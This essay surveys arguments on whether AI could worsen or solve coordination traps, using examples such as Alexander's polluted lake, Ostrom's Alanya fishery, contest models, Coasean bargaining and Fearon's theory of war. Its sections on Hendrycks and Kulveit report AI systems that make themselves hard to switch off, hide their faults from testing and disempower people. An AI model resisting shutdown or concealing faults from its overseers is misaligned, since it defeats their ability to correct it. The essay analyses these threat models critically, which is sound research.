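# Can AI escape the natural limits on coordination problems and start a self-feeding cycle of optimisation?

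## Coordination problems and the limits that hold them in balance

In a coordination problem, each party makes its best choice given what the others do, but all of them end up with a result they like less than one they could reach together. Fishers keep overfishing a stock they can see running down because their competitors would take whatever they left. States in an arms race keep buying weapons because their rivals do, even though all of them would rather spend less.

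Some writers on AI fear that it would let competition do damage that competition cannot do today. Others hope that it would help people make agreements they now fail to reach. Writers in both groups often add that AI, once it helps to build better AI, would keep improving in a self-feeding cycle known as recursive self-improvement. No single canonical text combines all these ideas, which come from writing on competition and evolution, bargaining theory, and recursive self-improvement. "Optimisation" in this literature means searching for whatever scores highest on some measure, such as profit, votes or number of offspring.

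### The polluted lake

Much of the discussion goes back to "Meditations on Moloch", an essay that the blogger Scott Alexander published in 2014. Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice, and Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. In *Moloch*, Ruby and Ravid explain that the term personifies the forces that push competitors into choices that make sense for each of them but leave everyone worse off. One of Alexander's fourteen examples is a polluted lake, which he had first worked out in a critique of libertarianism that he later reposted on his blog as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017).

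A thousand companies each own one fish farm on the lake. In clean water a farm earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month. A filter that removes the waste costs $300 a month to run. So if *n* farms run without filters, a farm with a filter earns 700 − *n* dollars and a farm without one earns 1,000 − *n*.

| Farms without a filter | A farm with a filter earns | A farm without a filter earns | Whole lake earns |
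|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 | $700 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

A farmer who switches off a filter saves $300 a month and loses $1 to the farm's own waste, for a gain of $299 however many other farms are filtering. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, so every filter switched off leaves the farms as a group $700 a month poorer.

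An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Universal filtering is not an equilibrium, because any farmer can go from earning $700 to $999 by defecting. The bottom row, where nobody filters, is an equilibrium, because a farmer who starts filtering again goes from earning nothing to losing $299. It is the only one here, because defecting always earns a farmer $299 more than filtering, however many others defect. Past 300 defectors, even the defectors earn less than the $700 they would all have had if everyone filtered, but none of them can earn more by acting alone.

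In Alexander's story, all but one of the farmers sign a pact to use filters. The holdout earns $999 a month while the signers earn $699, so the signers gradually switch off their own filters to match him. Each farmer would earn the most by being the only one who pollutes. Dividing the lake into private plots also fails, because waste drifts across the boundaries. Alexander's solution is for one farmer to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter.

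The two-player version of this structure is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, many people take it to show a conflict between individual and group rationality. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander on the blog Nintil, objects that true one-off dilemmas are rare. People mostly deal with each other repeatedly, and when they do, cooperation can also be an equilibrium.

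The lake's numbers partly support this. Suppose every farmer filters until one stops, after which nobody ever filters again. The first to stop makes $999 for one month and nothing afterwards, whereas a farmer who keeps filtering makes $700 every month. Cheating then pays only for someone who values each month's money at less than about 30 per cent of the previous month's, and few businesses are that impatient. But the threat works only if farmers can find out who has switched off a filter, and if 999 companies would each give up $700 a month to punish a breach that cost them $1 each. Both conditions seem doubtful on a lake this size.

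### Why things are not worse

If every competition worked like the one at the lake, it is hard to see how anything people value would have survived. Alexander argues that four restraints hold competition back, where a restraint is anything that stops competition from using up everything people value.

One limit is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they could want, so they need not fight over it until they breed and others arrive. Alexander thinks that humanity is in a similar period, in which people can spend time on art and philosophy without losing out to those who only compete. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives a reason to think this period may not last. If there is any ceiling on the wealth that a fixed stock of resources can yield, income per head must eventually stop growing, and population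 growth could then bring it back down to subsistence.

Physical limits also keep coordination problems in check. A slave owner who starved his slaves and kept them from sleeping would get less work out of them, so he has a reason to stop short of the worst he could do. A sect that wants as many children as possible still has to wait nine months for each pregnancy.

The need to please customers and voters also restrains competition. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia may be struggling to survive against other plantations, but its owners cannot let quality fall so far that Americans stop buying, or wages so far that nobody will pick the coffee. Politicians who want to keep their seats must likewise satisfy voters. Alexander regards this restraint as fragile. If the growers find a pesticide that raises the yield but sickens the drinkers, and the drinkers do not know, the growers can please their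 customers while harming them. Armstrong (2014), in *Moloch*, answered that information can partly solve this problem, since a plantation suffers once customers or journalists find out. One of his readers pointed to the American food industry, which had successfully lobbied for laws to stop activists from filming how it treats animals. Armstrong responded that such laws are themselves a product of coordination.

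Coordination is the last of the four, and the only one Alexander thinks might survive much better technology. It consists of rules and a way to enforce them. Governments provide both, and so do students who shun classmates for cheating.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that the list is incomplete and the view behind it too pessimistic. Competition wipes out everything else only when it is close to perfect, which requires, among other things, many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and full knowledge of the market. Real markets seldom come near that. Growers do not keep poisoning the coffee, most military budgets stay at a reasonable share of the economy, and plenty of employers pay more than the minimum wage. These observations are good evidence that restraint is strong at present, but they don't show which restraints are responsible. That matters a good deal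 if a new technology is about to weaken some of them and spare others. Mowshowitz grants that his reassurance would not hold against artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people can.

### A fishery that solved its problem

About a hundred people fished the inshore waters of Alanya, Turkey, many of them in boats with a crew of two or three. By the early 1970s they were fighting, at times violently, over the best places to set their nets, and the competition was raising everyone's costs. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) used the solution they found as evidence that such groups can solve these problems without a central authority or private property.

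Members of the local cooperative worked out a system through more than a decade of trial and error. Each September the fishers listed all the usable sites and everyone with a licence, whether or not they belonged to the cooperative. They spaced the sites so that a net at one would not block the fish from the next, and drew lots for starting places. Each boat moved one site east every day until January, then one site west every day until May, because the fish migrate back. The SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file from Arizona State University, lists 37 boats for 34 sites in 1983. In years like that, when there were more boats than sites, the extra crews drew blank lots and waited to rotate in.

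Hardly anyone cheated, because the fisher whose turn it was at a good site would be there at dawn and had the most reason to object to an intruder. The others would back that fisher because their own turns were coming. They settled the few breaches at the coffeehouse.

Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, worked out when a lottery of this sort can hold up among self-interested people. Take two fishers and two sites, one worth 14 and the other worth 6. If both fish the better site, they get 7 each. If they split up, the total rises from 14 to 20, but whoever drew the poor site gets 6 and would do better to join the other for 7. A lottery alone therefore fails when the sites differ this much. Rotation helps because it evens out the catches over a season, so each fisher averages 10, against 7 if both always fish the better site. A boat that stays on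 a good site also takes a different neighbour's turn each day. Monitoring takes the fishers almost no effort, since they see a breach almost at once.

The state played a small part. National law gave cooperatives a say over "local arrangements", and the mayor and the local gendarmes received a signed copy of the list each year. But officials neither wrote the rules nor enforced them, and the SES Library describes the agreement as not legally binding. Social sanctions and sometimes threats of violence kept people to it. The SES Library reports that no later news of the fishery could be found, so how long the system lasted is unknown.

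How far does Alanya carry over to the lake? Not very far, I suspect most readers will feel, and the differences are instructive.

A breach at Alanya harmed one person, who was there to see it, whereas a breach on the lake costs a thousand firms $1 each, and nobody can see it under the water. The Alanya rules also share out fishing spots, and none of the rules Ostrom lists caps the total catch. Ostrom wrote that some groups escape such traps while others go on destroying their own resources, perhaps because their members cannot talk to each other or have no way to build trust, because powerful people profit from the current arrangement, or because change comes too fast for them to adjust.

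### Two kinds of limit

People who speak of AI "escaping the limits" on coordination problems can mean either of two things, and the lake separates them.

Suppose that using a chemical would add $10 a month to a farm's own earnings but cost each of the 1,000 farms on the lake $1. Each farmer would gain by using it, but if they all did, every farm would go from breaking even to losing $990 a month. If nobody has invented the chemical, or a law forbids it, that limit keeps a bad equilibrium from getting worse, and escaping it would be dangerous.

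Suppose instead that the farmers want a filter pact but cannot get one. An obstacle to agreement is anything that stops parties from reaching or keeping a deal that would benefit them all. One obstacle is transaction costs, since gathering a thousand owners, haggling with them and inspecting their filters may cost more than the pact is worth to whoever organises it. Another is private information, since some owners may exaggerate what a filter costs them in the hope that others will pay them to sign. A third is commitment, since each owner's promise to keep filtering is hard to believe when the owner would gain $299 a month by breaking it. Assadi counts private information and commitment problems among the obstacles to coordination. Escape would be desirable here, and a cheap sensor that showed everyone whose filter was running would remove part of the difficulty.

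Coordination is itself a restraint, as with the law that already bans the chemical, but obstacles can keep people from passing the next such law. A technology that made agreement easier would therefore strengthen this restraint even while it weakened others. Not every agreement is good for outsiders, since the sensor that enforces a pact to use filters could also enforce price-fixing among the same farmers.

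### Two loops

The "self-feeding cycle" can refer to two loops. In the technical loop, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. In the competitive loop, rivalry drives AI development, and better AI speeds up or intensifies the rivalry.

The technical loop, in which AI systems improve their successors, and the competitive loop, in which rivals race each other, can each run without the other. A single laboratory with no competitors could use AI to improve AI, and two states could race to field AI weapons designed entirely by human engineers. The loops may also drive each other, if a firm that fears falling behind hands more of its research to AI and its faster progress alarms rivals into doing the same. But evidence that AI speeds up research does not show that rivalry is getting fiercer, or the reverse.

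### Where the positions part

Four positions have developed around these distinctions. The first is that AI will remove the restraints on harmful competition and may bring about an evolutionary future, one that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The second is that AI will make agreement so easy that people can negotiate their way out of the traps. The third is that one self-improving system could get far enough ahead of its rivals to end the competition, leaving a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. The fourth, held by sceptics, is that the other three rest on speculative assumptions about how AI improves and what it could then do.

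Three questions divide them:

- Does AI research speed itself up faster than it gets harder? The case for a single runaway system depends heavily on a yes, while the hope for cheaper agreement could survive a no.
- Do the obstacles to agreement fall as AI becomes more capable? Cheaper negotiation is of little use if the parties still cannot trust each other's promises.
- Does competition over AI wear away restraint? If it does, the restraints could fail before anyone has built the means of agreeing on new ones.

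## The view that AI removes the restraints on harmful competition

The restraints Alexander describes depend on facts about human beings. Spare resources last because people have few children, and coffee growers have to please customers because customers have wages to spend. People who expect AI to make competition more harmful argue that AI will change such facts faster than anyone can build new restraints.

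### When only copying counts

Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, explained the worry with an experiment from 1967. As Sotala tells it, the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of RNA from a virus in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself. He then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. In the dish, the RNA no longer needed the genes for the virus's protein coat, which only slowed copying, and the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from 4,500 bases, the units in which RNA stores information, to 220.

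Sotala thinks people resemble the original strand. They tell stories, enjoy company and have separate minds, partly because nobody can yet remove these traits. If people could edit their own desires, merge their minds or make copies of the best workers, those who removed whatever did not help them compete would gain an advantage. The rest would have to do the same or fall behind.

The dish was an unusually narrow environment, though, because Spiegelman supplied everything the RNA needed and a strand could get ahead only by copying faster. An economy rewards many things, and one of Sotala's readers objected that human development has so far gone the opposite way. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when selection rewards a single trait, but not that AI would make economic life that narrow.

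Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described two ways AI might remove the restraints on harmful competition. Both involve uploads, minds that run on computers as detailed copies of human brains. In the first scenario, uploads start buying arithmetic from specialised software modules, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives. Those that insist on thinking for themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody conscious in it. In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious, but play, friendship and humour no longer help anyone to compete, so the minds that spread are those that do nothing but drudgery.

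Bostrom argues that competition would tighten this much because incomes stay high only while the economy grows faster than the population. Today most people do not want as many children as they could have, and children take years to grow up, but uploads could copy themselves at once. If their number doubled every day, one upload would become more than eight billion in 33 days. Steady doubling would soon outpace even space colonisation at the speed of light, which would add resources only in proportion to the square of the time elapsed.

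Bostrom does not predict either scenario. He wants to weaken the belief that evolution reliably leads somewhere good, and he raises several objections himself. Art and jokes might survive as signals of ability, like a peacock's tail, but he suspects that future minds could prove their abilities more efficiently by hiring an auditor. Error-checked copying could prevent random mutations, but minds would still change as they learned and swapped modules, and some people alive today would copy themselves without limit if they could. Less efficient minds might also survive by joining the winning side in a war, if the members of an alliance could bind themselves to it permanently.

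Mental modules might work well only when they fit one another, in bundles about the size of a human mind. If so, the outsourcers would have no advantage, and the first scenario would fail. Bostrom replies only that there is no good reason to be confident that modules work this way.

Nobody can upload a mind yet, but AI systems are already software that people can copy, so the population argument applies to AI workers better than the story about lost consciousness does. Bostrom also describes two ways people might lose to such competitors. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might keep what they have while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. He considers even the second a disaster, because the competitors would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

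### Lions, gazelles and fishing nets

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, Daniel Schmachtenberger, an independent thinker on the future of civilisation, contrasts evolution with invention. Mutations arise in lions and gazelles at similar rates. If lions become a little faster, they catch the slower gazelles, and the next generation of gazelles is faster too, so neither side gets far ahead. People who make tools don't have to wait for mutations, so they can improve a thousandfold while their prey stays the same. Lions that improved that quickly would eat all the gazelles and then starve. Schmachtenberger compares a shark, which can catch only so many fish in an hour, with a fishing boat that drags a mile-long net.

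Schmachtenberger concludes that rivalry combined with ever more powerful technology must eventually destroy civilisation. The lion comparison supports part of this. Fish cannot copy the net, so the boat keeps its advantage over them. But rival fishing fleets can copy it, and Schmachtenberger himself says that competitors quickly reverse-engineer each new tool. His argument therefore gives more support to the claim that competitors damage everything around them than to the claim that one competitor will leave the others behind.

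Jim Rutt, the show's host, suggested a milder remedy. Governments could charge companies for the harm they cause, communities could manage shared resources in the ways Ostrom described, and reformers could reduce the influence of money on politics. Schmachtenberger called this impossible, in part because whoever profits from a harm can spend the profits on influencing the law. That seems too strong, because industry influence can delay or weaken such laws but doesn't always prevent them. Governments limited CFCs, which were damaging the ozone layer, even though companies were making money from them.

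### How much rivals burn

The Tullock contest, a standard model in economics, shows one way AI could make competition more wasteful. Suppose *n* rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. Each rival spends an amount *x*, which it never gets back, and wins with a probability equal to its *x*ˢ divided by the sum of everyone's *x*ˢ. The exponent *s* measures how decisive spending is. At *s* = 0, every rival has an equal chance of winning, whatever it spends. The higher *s* is, the more reliably the biggest spender wins.

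A rival that spends *x* while each of the others spends *y* gains, on average,

*V* · *x*ˢ / (*x*ˢ + (*n* − 1)*y*ˢ) − *x*.

We find the rival's best choice by setting the derivative of its payoff with respect to *x* to zero. In a symmetric equilibrium everyone spends the same, so *x* = *y*, and each rival spends *s*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², for a total of *s*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*.

| *s* | Chance of winning for a rival who spends twice as much as the other | Share of the prize that two rivals burn | Share that ten rivals burn |
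|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 25% | 45% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% | – |

The last cell is empty because the formula holds only up to *s* = *n*/(*n* − 1). Beyond that point the rivals would spend more than they could expect to win, so each would do better to stay out.

When two companies lobby for a $100 million contract, with *s* = 1, each spends $25 million and has an even chance of winning, for an average gain of $25 million. If both halved their spending, their chances would be the same and each would gain $37.5 million on average. But neither can count on the other to hold back, because if one cuts its spending to $12.5 million, the other does best by spending about $22.9 million, which gives it a 65 per cent chance of winning and an average gain of $41.8 million.

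AI might raise *s* by making it easier to turn money into work. Human experts need years of training and can't be copied, whereas a company can run more copies of an AI system for the price of the computing power (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025). Suppose a company's chance of winning is proportional to the useful work it does, but work grows only with the square root of spending, because each new employee is harder to find and manage than the last. Then *s* is 0.5. If AI makes work proportional to spending, *s* rises to 1, and two rivals together waste half the value of the prize instead of a quarter.

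This mechanism alone would not raise *s* above 1. AI might even lower *s* if rivals can cheaply imitate whatever the biggest spender discovers. The model also does not establish how large *s* is in any real market, so it supports the claim that AI could make contests more wasteful but does not show that it will.

The model also treats all spending as waste. That is reasonable for lobbying, but companies that compete through research may produce useful inventions. It also assumes that the rivals are equally matched, and unequal contests waste less. If AI made each dollar one company spent as effective as four of its rival's, the two would waste 32 per cent of the prize at *s* = 1, compared with 50 per cent for equal rivals, and the stronger company would win 80 per cent of the time. In other respects the model understates the harm from competition. It assumes that rivals can stay out and lose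 nothing, which may not be true of a state in an arms race, and it leaves out the effects on bystanders.

### A little altruism and some foresight

José Luis Ricón, who wrote the reply to Alexander on Nintil, thinks such models go wrong by assuming that people are entirely selfish. He suggests that the outlook is much better if people are only 95 per cent selfish.

A small amount of altruism would do little to restrain competition in these examples. On Alexander's lake, a farmer who valued a neighbour's dollar at 5 cents would still pollute, because the $299 gain would outweigh the others' combined loss of $999, which the farmer would count as about $50. Altruism alone would keep the filters running only if each farmer valued a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents or more. In the contest model, rivals who value each other's dollars at 5 cents spend 5 per cent less on competing than selfish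 ones.

Ricón relies on a contract rather than altruism to clean the lake. The contract takes effect only if all the farmers sign it, and a court then fines anyone who breaks it. A farmer who refuses gets nothing, because the lake stays dirty, while one who signs can expect $700 a month. Someone might still hold out for a payment from the others, and Ricón accepts that courts would then have to settle who had the right to pollute. Altruism plays a smaller part by giving people a reason to take the trouble to set up such rules.

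Ricón is more persuasive on foresight. Unlike evolution, people can see a meteorite coming and prepare for it. In 2000, staff at the payment companies PayPal and X.com were working themselves to exhaustion to beat each other. The companies merged because both feared that a financial crash would ruin them first. Ricón also cites research that found no race to the bottom in air pollution, although he notes some evidence of one in employment protection.

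Ricón is mainly defending the present, and Sotala and Bostrom could agree with most of what he says about today's markets. He expects people to restrain uploads through rights, much as they restrain each other now, but he says he has not solved the problems of competing uploads or a badly designed superintelligence.

### Selection among AI systems

Foresight helps only if the people who choose AI systems can tell what they are choosing. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection will shape AI whatever individual developers intend. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for selection: the members of a population must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Things without genes can meet these conditions. Web browsers do, for example, and Chrome spread while Internet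 Explorer died out.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet the conditions for natural selection. Armies, companies and private users want different things, so there will be many kinds of AI. Developers copy and modify earlier systems, and even when they train a new one from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. People will adopt some systems more widely than others.

He expects this process to favour selfish systems, by which he means systems whose behaviour spreads their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. For example, if one AI system is easy to switch off and another is so deeply involved in a company's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance, the company is more likely to keep the second. A system that only seems useful can also spread just as well as a useful one if its users cannot tell the difference.

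Animals often cooperate, so selection does not always produce selfishness. But Hendrycks doubts that the usual causes of cooperation would protect people. Returning favours makes sense only while each side has something to offer, so AIs may come to have as little reason to cooperate with people as people have to cooperate with ravens. Animals help their relatives because they share genes, but AIs share no genes with people. Cooperative groups may beat uncooperative ones, but a group made up only of AIs might beat one that also had to support people.

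AI systems do not vary and inherit traits exactly as organisms do. In some ways they inherit traits better, since a program can be copied exactly. But exact copying also removes the random errors that biological evolution depends on, and developers can change a system on purpose or restore an earlier version. Schmachtenberger also fears competition, but he warns against using evolutionary theory to explain human systems, because people design technology deliberately.

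These differences do not stop selection, but they can change its direction. Lewontin's conditions do not determine which traits will spread. Dog breeding meets all of them and has produced many friendly dogs, because breeders wanted friendliness and could recognise it.

Whether unsafe AI agents spread can depend on how many of them developers catch. Suppose that 1 per cent of AI agents cut corners on safety, and that companies copy them 10 per cent more often than careful agents because they finish their work sooner. The ratio of corner-cutters to careful agents then grows by 10 per cent each generation, and the corner-cutters are in the majority after 49 generations. If developers find and withdraw 10 per cent of the corner-cutters in every generation, the ratio is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 each time, and the corner-cutters slowly disappear. If developers catch only 5 per cent, the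 ratio is multiplied by 1.045, and the corner-cutters are in the majority after 105 generations.

So testing has to remove bad variants faster than competition multiplies them. Hendrycks argues that it may not, because AI systems may change quickly and capable ones may hide their faults. His historical evidence is weaker. He points out that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, while the learning systems that replaced it are much harder to understand. This is evidence that developers gave up transparency for performance, but a system can be hard to understand without being selfish.

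### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that could arise even if every AI system did what its owner asked. People influence institutions through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting, but also because institutions cannot run without them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of the country's income pays for labour. A café serves the coffee people want because they have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their work.

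If AI does people's work more cheaply, firms that keep their workers will lose business to firms that replace them. Wages then shrink as a share of the economy, and companies face less pressure to make what ordinary people want. That would undermine Alexander's third restraint, the need to please customers.

AI might make governments less dependent on their citizens, too. Governments have long needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, which gave rulers a reason to educate and listen to them. Rentier states, which rely largely on income from oil or other resources, depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. Kulveit and colleagues fear that taxes on AI companies would have the same effect. AI could also replace police and soldiers, who can currently refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

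Oil wealth alone does not determine whether a country stays democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But it still taxes its citizens and relies on them to run the state, so it does not show how a democracy would fare if it needed neither their taxes nor their work.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if voters used the government to protect themselves from the economy, say by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, the problem would move from the economy to the state. Citizens living on state payments would depend on the state, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Companies can also use their growing wealth to resist regulation, as the tobacco industry did for decades. People might stay rich in absolute terms but lose their say in how the economy runs. In the worst case, AI firms might outbid them for land and energy until they could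 not afford to live.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. As people lose work and influence, they may organise, vote for restrictions or refuse to use the technology. They may do so early, because people react to what they expect, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks these reactions could slow, redirect or reverse the spread of AI. He expects that they might include serious social conflict, and he does not claim that they would make AI safe.

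His criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They argue that resistance would become harder as AI spread, but they do not estimate how strong it would be at first. Timing may matter more than either side acknowledges. A strike works while employers still need the strikers, so people have the most leverage early in the change, though they may also have the least reason to use it then.

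### Three ways out

Assadi asks what could stop competition from producing an evolutionary future, and gives the rise of farming as an example of how one can come about. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they grew more numerous and took over the land, although early farmers were worse fed and more often ill. Nobody chose this outcome for humanity. Ricón instead blames much of the harm on ignorance about diet and a taste for war.

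Assadi finds three things that could prevent a repeat. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that hardly anyone wants. Strong coordination between separate states could do the same, as it did with CFCs. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans could do this until farming peoples had ships that could reach them.

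If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, then its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who gives each safeguard a 50 per cent chance of working, even after the others have failed, must put the probability at 12.5 per cent or more. Getting it below 1 per cent would require about 80 per cent confidence in each. Assadi leaves out futures in which humanity first dies out or loses control to AI, so the overall figure would be somewhat lower. He argues that people need very confident beliefs about the future to dismiss the possibility, though he does not defend any particular number.

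The argument's weak point is its assumption that competition always prevails when the safeguards are missing. Many competitively disadvantageous practices survive today. Assadi gives the example of countries that restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer. He replies that technology now changes too fast for selection to eliminate such practices, and that selection might do so if progress slowed. That is possible, but it weakens the claim that competition must prevail to a claim that it might, given enough time. Someone who thought competition would prevail only half the time without any of the safeguards would cut the 12.5 per cent to about 6.

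Assadi also suggests that AI could work against an evolutionary future. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not die, and their owners could copy them exactly or reset any whose goals had drifted. A society that used such systems to enforce its rules might keep its values for a very long time. But this would protect it only from internal change, and a rival that cared only about growth could still overtake it unless one of the three safeguards was also in place.

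## The view that AI makes agreement cheap enough to end the traps

One of Assadi's three safeguards against an evolutionary future is strong coordination between parties that remain separate. Such coordination is rare because agreements are hard to make and harder to keep. Some writers expect AI to make both easier, so that people could bargain their way out of traps like the polluted lake without a king or a world government.

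### Coase's argument

The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people whose activities harm each other will reach an efficient result on their own if everyone's rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. Here, "efficient" means that no further deal could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

Suppose every farm on the lake is filtering and one farmer wants to stop. He would gain $299 a month, and the other 999 farmers would lose $1 each. If they have a right to clean water, he must buy their permission, but they will want at least $999 and stopping is worth only $299 to him. If he has a right to pollute, they can pay him to keep filtering, and any payment between $299 and $999 leaves both sides better off. The filter stays on in both cases, and the law affects only whether the others pay him.

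Bargaining does not always end in clean water. If the farmer's waste cost each farm only 20 cents, he would gain $299.80 by polluting and the others would lose $199.80 between them. He would pollute no matter who held the right. If the others held it, he could pay them $199.80 for their losses and still come out $100 ahead.

In practice, the transaction costs of a deal among a thousand owners can easily exceed the gain, which is one reason governments usually regulate pollution instead of leaving neighbours to negotiate over it.

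### An agent for everyone

Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI could bring bargaining much closer to Coase's ideal. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them all day. If a family's child has asthma, their agent sets a high price for diesel vans to use the street, and a van's agent either pays it or picks another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, all the agents drop their prices at once. Krier thinks a deal that takes $10,000 of legal work today might cost pennies, and that 10,000 residents could form a bloc against a polluting factory almost instantly.

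On the lake, the savings look enormous if every pair of farms needs its own contract. A thousand farms make 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. At $10 a contract, the farmers would pay about $5 million and take roughly seven months to earn it back, since they gain $700,000 a month when they all filter. At 10 cents a contract, they would pay $49,950 and earn it back in about two days.

But separate contracts are the most expensive way to agree. If all the farmers signed one document, at $10 a signature, they would pay $10,000, which is less than half a day's gain. So the cost of paperwork can't be the main reason this lake stays dirty. Each farmer still gains $299 a month by switching off the filter after signing, and a cheaper contract won't change that unless it also makes cheating easier to catch or punish.

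Even when bargaining takes little effort, people can also hold out for more. A homeowner might demand an absurd sum before letting a developer build next door. Krier suggests that the owners form a club in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He says owners would then do best to answer honestly, because an inflated figure could prevent the deal without raising their own payment.

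That is true only if the owners' figures don't affect the price. Suppose ten owners would each accept $10,000, the developer can afford $250,000, and the club asks for ten times the highest figure anyone enters. An owner who enters $20,000 doubles everyone's payment, and the developer still agrees. Another of Krier's remedies, taxing owners on whatever value they claim, works better here because exaggerating then costs them money.

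Krier does not expect agents to replace the state. Someone must decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. That choice affects more than who gets paid, because a poor farmer may sell a valuable right cheaply to get cash. Krier would start from existing law and let democracies revise it. Courts would still enforce the contracts, and the state would have to stop people who want to release a deadly pathogen, since they have no interest in bargaining.

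Governments are harder to bind to agreements. Krier accepts that no outside court can hold a ruler to a bargain, but he hopes public records of every deal and automated audits would make it harder for officials to steal. Audits help only while someone can punish what they uncover, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would take this power away from ordinary citizens.

Some transaction costs are useful. One of Krier's readers noted that AI lets job applicants send tailored CVs by the hundred, so employers learn less than they used to from a carefully written application about who really wants the job. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but also to clog markets with requests and make prices harder to compare. They leave open whether people would gain overall.

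### Why rational parties still fight

Parties may fail to agree even when bargaining takes no time or effort. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, when war harms both sides and they would do better to agree on the same outcome without it.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth $100 billion. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of taking all of it, and each side spends $10 billion. War is then worth $50 billion to A and $30 billion to B, on average. If they divide the territory so that A gets anything between $50 billion and $70 billion of it, both do better than by fighting. In general, if the prize is worth *V*, A wins with probability *p*, and the war costs the two sides *a* and *b*, then both prefer any division that gives A between

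*pV* − *a* and *pV* + *b*.

If war costs anything and the states can split the prize, there is always a division that both prefer to fighting. Fearon concludes that rational states fight mainly because of private information or commitment problems. He gives less weight to prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, because the side that gives one up can accept money or a concession on something else.

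To see how private information causes war, suppose A doesn't know how strong B is. A weak B would win 40 per cent of the time, as before, and a strong B would win 60 per cent of the time. A weak B will accept slightly more than $30 billion, but a strong B will fight rather than accept less than $50 billion. If A offers $50 billion, it is certain of peace and keeps $50 billion. If it offers $30 billion, it keeps $70 billion when B is weak, but when B is strong it gets a war worth $30 billion. If A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B is weak, the low offer is worth $58 billion on average, so A makes it and accepts a 30 per cent risk of war. Powell (2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return, because a more generous offer makes war less likely but leaves A with less.

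A strong B would like to tell A how strong it is. But a weak B would say it was just as strong to get $50 billion instead of $30 billion, so A has no reason to believe the claim.

A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides know everything. Suppose A and B agree that A should have 60 per cent of the territory. Once A has it, A is stronger and may come back for the rest. B knows this before it signs, so B may choose to fight instead. Fearon explains preventive wars in the same way. A declining state may attack a rising one because the rising state cannot make a reliable promise about how it will use its future strength. AI could create problems of this kind, though it might also help to solve them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to the race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and argues that private information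 and especially commitment problems create a serious risk that rivals will attack a state that is about to build it.

### Proofs, mediators and deposits

If B could prove its strength, A would offer $50 billion to a strong B and $30 billion to a weak one, and neither would fight. But sometimes the proof would destroy the strength. Assadi notes, for example, that the United States would find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack without helping an attacker find them.

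Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge proofs might help. These cryptographic methods let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else, much as a person might prove they are over 18 without giving their date of birth. But they can prove only that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result, so somebody still has to establish that the data describe real submarines. A leader's willingness to fight is even harder to prove, because lie detectors are unreliable. Assadi thinks AI decision-makers might be easier to read than human ones, but he warns that technology could just as well aid deception.

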